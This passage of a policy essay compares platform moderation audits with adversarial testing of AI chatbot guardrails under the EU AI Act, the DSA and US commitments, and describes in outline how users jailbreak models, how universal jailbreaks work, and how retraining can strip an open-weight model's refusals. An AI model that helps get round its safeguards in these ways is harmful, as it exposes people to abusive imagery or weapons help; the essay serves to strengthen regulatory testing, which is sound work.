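### Promised audits in the United States

The US has no federal law like Article 55. Instead, six companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments dated 29 September 2026.

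The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for choosing auditors. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. If the standards cover only internal controls, an auditor might confirm that a company red-teams its models on schedule without finding out whether the guardrails withstand an attack. This has already happened with platforms, whose auditors often examined procedures without testing the filters.

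Three recent California bills proposed compulsory audits, but none of those audit requirements became law. SB 1047 would have required yearly independent audits of the developers of the largest models, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 became law in 2025 after lawmakers removed an audit duty that would have begun in 2030. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how far they used outside evaluators. SB 243, also from 2025, covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. An early version required regular third-party audits. The final law instead requires a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and yearly reports from July 2027.

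Some support for audits comes from the industry itself. In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, jointly proposed a California ballot measure that included independent audits of the risks that chatbots pose to children. In Michigan, House Bill 4668, introduced in 2025, would require the largest AI developers to hire an auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety protocol. That standard has the same weakness as BDO's audit of X, because a company with an undemanding protocol can pass easily.

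The main rules and promises compare as follows:

| Rule or promise | Who it covers | Adversarial test | Outsider involved | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Required | Not required | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Companies that signed | Required | Evaluator, with two exceptions | Published July 2025 |
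| AI Act, new ban in Article 5 | Providers of any size | Not mentioned, but hard to do without | Not required | 2 December 2026 |
| DSA, for ChatGPT | OpenAI | Mostly up to the auditor | Yearly auditor, whom OpenAI pays | January 2027 |
| White House accord | Six companies | Depends on standards still to come | Auditor, whom the company hires | By 31 December 2026 |

### What AI regulators can learn from platform audits

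People get past AI guardrails much as they get past a platform's moderation filter, by changing the input until it gets through. The basic design of an adversarial test therefore applies to both.

The wording of the two laws is also vague. The DSA requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, and auditors often relied on the company's own definitions of those terms. The same could happen with the AI Act's "reasonable and adequate", but testers of AI models have a better basis for judgment. They can send the same requests to several companies' models, as Reuters did, and if three refuse what the fourth accepts, better safeguards were evidently possible. Because recital 12 links adequacy to the state of the art, a regulator could use such a comparison as evidence. The comparison wouldn't help if every model failed, and nearly every model has failed against the most determined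 attackers.

Auditors may depend even more on their clients when they test AI models. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so a specialist laboratory with four such clients could lose a quarter of its income by upsetting one. X has already replaced an auditor that criticised it. Companies can also restrict a laboratory's access to new models, which could hurt it as much as losing a contract. This dependence strengthens the case for letting regulators assign the testers.

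Auditors' habit of giving no conclusion during an investigation would be especially harmful here. If ChatGPT's auditor did the same, the AI Office's first point of entry would contain no findings when the Commission suspected a problem. The Commission could prevent this by instructing auditors to run the tests and report the figures even if they withhold a conclusion.

Regulators would have to guard test results for AI models more carefully than those for platforms, because a universal jailbreak can unlock answers on many dangerous subjects, whereas a list of misspelled slurs helps people get slurs past one kind of filter. But a company that runs its model on its own servers can repair it for all users at once. Anthropic dealt with the jailbreak of Fable 5 in about three weeks. A regulator could therefore often publish results for hosted models sooner than the 90 days that would suit a platform's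 filter.

### What outsiders can see

Grok posted its sexualised images publicly on X, so campaigners were able to sample them and estimate the scale of the problem within weeks. Outsiders can't sample images that people make in private chats. The Reuters reporters found that Grok still produced sexualised images after X had announced its restrictions, but they had to make the requests themselves and couldn't tell how many other users were doing the same.

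Campaigners and researchers partly make up for weak audits of platforms, because they can see posts that the filters missed. They can do much less of this with chatbots, where conversations are private. This is an argument for requiring stronger testing of AI models than of platforms. A regulator would also need the company's records to find out how often people obtain forbidden answers in practice, with protection for users' privacy.

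Chatbots are easier to test than moderation systems in one respect, because a forbidden answer in a private chat normally reaches only the tester. Official testers can therefore attack the live service, unless the company suspends their accounts, and they need a test copy less often. Mast notes that chatbot developers study their services' behaviour in laboratory experiments, and he wants the assessment also to cover how people in the EU use the services.

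### Everyday abuse and rare disasters

Moderation is a good model for guardrails against harms that happen every day. Thousands of people asked Grok for sexualised images, so whether it refused 30% or 99% of those requests made a large difference. The regulator can set a target for the refusal rate and track it, as it would for a platform's filter.

A refusal rate is a far less useful measure for weapons. Perhaps only ten people a year would seriously try to use a chatbot to make a biological weapon, and each can try hundreds of times. Stopping 99.9% of single attempts instead of 99% matters little if a skilled person can still get through in an afternoon. Testers should measure how much time, money and expertise breaking the safeguards takes, as the AI Security Institute and FAR.AI have done. A legal standard could then require, for example, that a team with a given level of skill finds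 no universal jailbreak within 100 hours. The standard would have to describe the team carefully, because a weaker team would make any model look safer.

The balance between missed harm and overblocking also changes. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a wrongful block, it makes sense to block every request with more than a 0.1% chance of harm. That threshold would be absurd for hate speech because it would remove huge amounts of lawful debate. It may be reasonable for detailed questions about growing a dangerous virus, especially if legitimate researchers can apply for wider access.

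A regulator therefore shouldn't combine these harms in one score, because a model could refuse almost every request for fake nude images and still be jailbroken in ten minutes to help with weapons.

### Frequent updates and testing before release

A DSA audit covers a year, which is long for a platform's filter and too long for an AI model. During 2026, OpenAI moved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 and then to GPT-6. An audit report on ChatGPT published in early 2028 will partly describe models that OpenAI has replaced.

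The better precedent in the DSA is the duty to assess risks before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. For guardrails, that would mean a full adversarial test before each major release and a short repeat test after smaller changes. The company shouldn't decide alone which changes are small. Replacing one classifier may matter more than renaming the model, so the regulator could require a repeat test whenever any part of the guardrails changes.

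Testing before release has an advantage over auditing afterwards because the company can fix a weakness before anyone exploits it. The code of practice already calls for such testing, and the ban in Article 5 gives companies a reason to do it, since they can break the ban simply by putting an unsafe system on the market. But testers may not get to try the final safeguards, as happened with GPT-5.5. A second test soon after launch would show whether the released system has the same safeguards that the testers approved.

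### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers, have no real equivalent in platform regulation. Whoever runs the model can leave out the guardrails around it. The refusals it learned in training remain, but further training may remove them too. If testers find a serious weakness after release, the developer can publish a better version but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

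The new ban covers such models only in part. A developer is responsible for output that people can obtain "without requiring significant technical modification", and under recital 12 the corrections it must make depend on how it released the model. Typing a clever request is clearly not a technical modification, while retraining a model on thousands of nude images probably is. The common case of downloading a small add-on file that someone else has trained falls in between, because it takes little skill but does change the model. The Commission's guidelines ought to settle whether it counts.

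Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, want the EU to explicitly cover the misuse of open-weight models. They searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material, and linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to such material. Only eight of these, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. For 22, a page placed a link to a nudify app next to their biography or portrait, and many other matches were requests or leftover search results.

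They also find, more importantly for testing, that most of the harm occurs on small sites, many of them offshore, while the DSA's strictest duties cover only the largest services. Better guardrails on ChatGPT or Grok would not stop a small site that runs an open-weight model without guardrails. The ban applies to small providers too, but an adversarial test adds little against a site whose purpose is to make fake nude images of people. Authorities need to find its operator, cut off its payments or remove it from search results.

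For an open-weight model, only a test before release can prevent the first harmful copies from spreading. That test should therefore include cheap attempts to retrain the model as well as requests designed to get around its safeguards. If a few hours of retraining turn out to disable the safeguards, the developer can still remove dangerous material from the training data, release a weaker version or keep the model on its own servers.
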